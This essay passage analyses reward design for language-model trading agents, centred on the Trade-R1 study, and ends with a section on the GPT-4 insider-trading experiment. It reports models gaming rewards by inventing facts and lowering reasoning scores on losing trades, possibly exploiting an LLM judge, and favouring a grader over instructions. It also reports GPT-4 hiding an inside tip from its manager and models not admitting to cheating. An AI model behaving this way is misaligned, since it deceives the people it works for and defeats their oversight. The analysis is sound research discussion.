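A reward model stays fixed while the language model's answers drift away from those that people compared, but developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Markets change whether or not the agent does, and nobody can order more market data. A year of trading contains only about 25 non-overlapping ten-day periods.

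An unwanted goblin in a chatbot's answer does almost no harm, and a developer can read thousands of trial answers before releasing the chatbot. A trading agent that experiments with real money can lose it, which gives developers a reason to train in simulators, even though an agent can exploit a simulator's errors. Losses from live trading show up in the owner's account, but harm to other traders does not.

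### A market return multiplied by a judge's score

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, combined the two kinds of reward. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to read about 30,000 tokens of news and market data, write out its reasoning, and then choose Chinese shares. Its market reward, r, was the return on the chosen shares over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies.

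Another language model judged the reasoning, using the passages that a search program had selected as most relevant to the chosen shares. It scored whether those passages supported the reasoning, whether the choice followed from the reasoning, and whether the passages supported the choice. The average of these three scores, s, ranged from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on both Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025.

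| Reward used in training | Chinese return | Chinese judge score | US return | US judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| r | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| r + 2s | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Asymmetric formula | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

When trained with market return as the only reward, the model earned more on Chinese shares than the untrained model, but its judge score halved and the rate at which it invented facts rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that it had memorised which shares did well in the training period and was making up reasons for buying them. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so training did not penalise the model when its reasoning got worse.

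An obvious remedy is to multiply the return by the judge's score. Sun and colleagues tried r × s, and the average score was 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. They conclude that the model had learned to lower its score on losing trades to reduce the penalty. Their asymmetric formula removes the incentive:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

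The table compares the formulas for a trade that gains or loses 4%.

| Return (r, in %) | Judge score (s) | r × s | Asymmetric formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| +4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| −4 | 0.9 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| −4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −6.8 |

Bad reasoning shrinks a loss from 3.6 to 1.2 under multiplication, but increases it from 4.4 to 6.8 under the asymmetric formula. With the asymmetric formula, the better-argued answer on a losing trade always gets the higher reward.

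However, the model writes its reasoning ten days before anyone knows the return, so it cannot wait for a loss and then argue badly. Its incentive depends on how a higher score changes the reward on average. Under multiplication, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the expected return, which is close to zero for most trades and negative for those likely to lose. Under the asymmetric formula, it adds 0.1 times the expected absolute return, which is always positive. If a trade is equally likely to gain or lose 4%, raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 adds nothing on average under multiplication and 2.4 under the asymmetric formula. This also explains why multiplication gave low scores even on profitable trades, where 0.71 was still well below the untrained model's overall average of 0.90.

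Trades with weak evidence probably receive lower scores and also lose money more often, whatever the reward, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.58 may not be evasion. The asymmetric version scored 0.97 on losing trades, but its overall average was also 0.97, which leaves almost no room for a gap. Splitting the untrained model's scores in the same way would show how much of the difference existed before training.

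The simple sum, r + 2s, also fixes the incentive, because a higher score adds the same amount to the reward whether the trade gains or loses. This version reached an average score of 0.96.

The asymmetric formula has its own loophole. When s is above 0.75, it gives gains more weight than losses. A well-argued trade with s = 0.9 and an even chance of gaining or losing 4% has an expected reward of (5.6 − 4.4)/2, or 0.6, although it makes no money on average. With gains and losses of 8%, the expected reward doubles to 1.2. The formula therefore rewards the model for choosing volatile shares and arguing for them well. The results don't show whether the model learned to do this. On Chinese shares, the largest fall from a peak was 12.0% with the asymmetric formula and 9.8% for the untrained model, but it was also 12.0% with the simple sum, which has no such loophole.

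### How much the experiment supports

The test covered four months of a strongly rising market. The CSI 300 gained 17.9% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.3, higher than any model achieved on Chinese shares, so the models' extra returns came with a proportionally larger increase in risk. Sun and colleagues trained models of only one size.

No trained version beat the untrained model on American shares. The asymmetric version came closest, 1.6 percentage points behind, and it was 2.7 points ahead of the version trained on return alone. Across five training runs, its return on American shares had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so chance could explain either difference. The evidence that the asymmetric reward helps a model trade well in a new market is weak.

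The judge's scores need similar caution. The fall to 0.44 is more informative than the rise to 0.97, because the version that fell never trained on the judge's score. The version that reached 0.97 did, and may have learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly. On American shares it scored 0.78, barely above the untrained model's 0.77. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step and acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to exploit the judge.

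*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models against judges with known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In several settings, the models learned to exploit the bias and then did worse on the intended tasks than models trained with an unbiased judge. A firm using a judge like the one in *Trade-R1* should therefore have people, or at least a different judge, check a sample of the reasoning.

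### Does fitting noise count as reward hacking?

Sun and colleagues say that noisy market returns lead to reward hacking, a term researchers use in both broader and narrower ways. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite sample, while the real aim includes doing well on new data. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Chinese AI developer Qwen, applies the term when an agent actively games the tests, for instance by finding the official solution online, but not when wrong code passes because the tests are incomplete.

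The narrower usage separates overfitting from reward hacking, as the section on backtests did. This helps developers because the two problems need different fixes.

The phrase "reward hacking" lumps together several problems in *Trade-R1*. The model kept its advantage on later Chinese dates, which it should have lost if it had only memorised noise, though perhaps the same shares kept rising. Its poor results on American shares show a failure of generalisation, because what it learned did not transfer. The decline in its reasoning comes from a missing term in the reward and would happen even if returns contained no noise. As with market manipulation, whether that decline is reward hacking depends on what the model's owner wants. It matters to an adviser who has to justify each recommendation to clients, but may not matter to a fund that wants only returns. The clearest candidate for reward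 hacking is a model that shrinks its losses under r × s by reasoning badly, because it would keep gaining from this however much market data it saw.

### A prompted model that hid its insider trading

One well-known experiment on AI and trading involved no profit reward. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as an investment manager in a simulated firm under pressure to perform. GPT-4 received an inside tip, traded on it, and left it out of its report to a fictional manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie.

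This is not reward hacking in the sense used for trained trading agents, because nobody was training GPT-4 on the profit from these trades. The experiment therefore cannot show that rewarding profit teaches a model to break the law. Dharna and colleagues leave it out of their main collection because they wanted behaviour that surprised researchers working on something else, and this scenario was a staged test for misconduct.

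*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment does not establish that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own, because the model was continuing a story in which a character behaves dishonestly. The rate at which GPT-4 made the trade changed greatly when the instructions strongly discouraged insider trading instead of encouraging profit.

The objection is a good one against claims about GPT-4's intentions, but a firm that let such a model manage an account would still have to deal with the illegal trade. The firm cannot rely on instructions to prevent such trades, since asking models not to cheat made no difference in METR's example. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

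Training might still make such behaviour more likely. Rogero describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, studied what OpenAI's o3 model does when a person's instructions conflict with what a grader rewards. The model increasingly favoured the grader as its training progressed. To test the effect of a profit reward in a similar way, researchers could run the insider-trading scenario on a model like Qwen3-8B before and after training it on market returns alone. If the model used the tip or hid it more often after training, the profit reward would be a likely cause.
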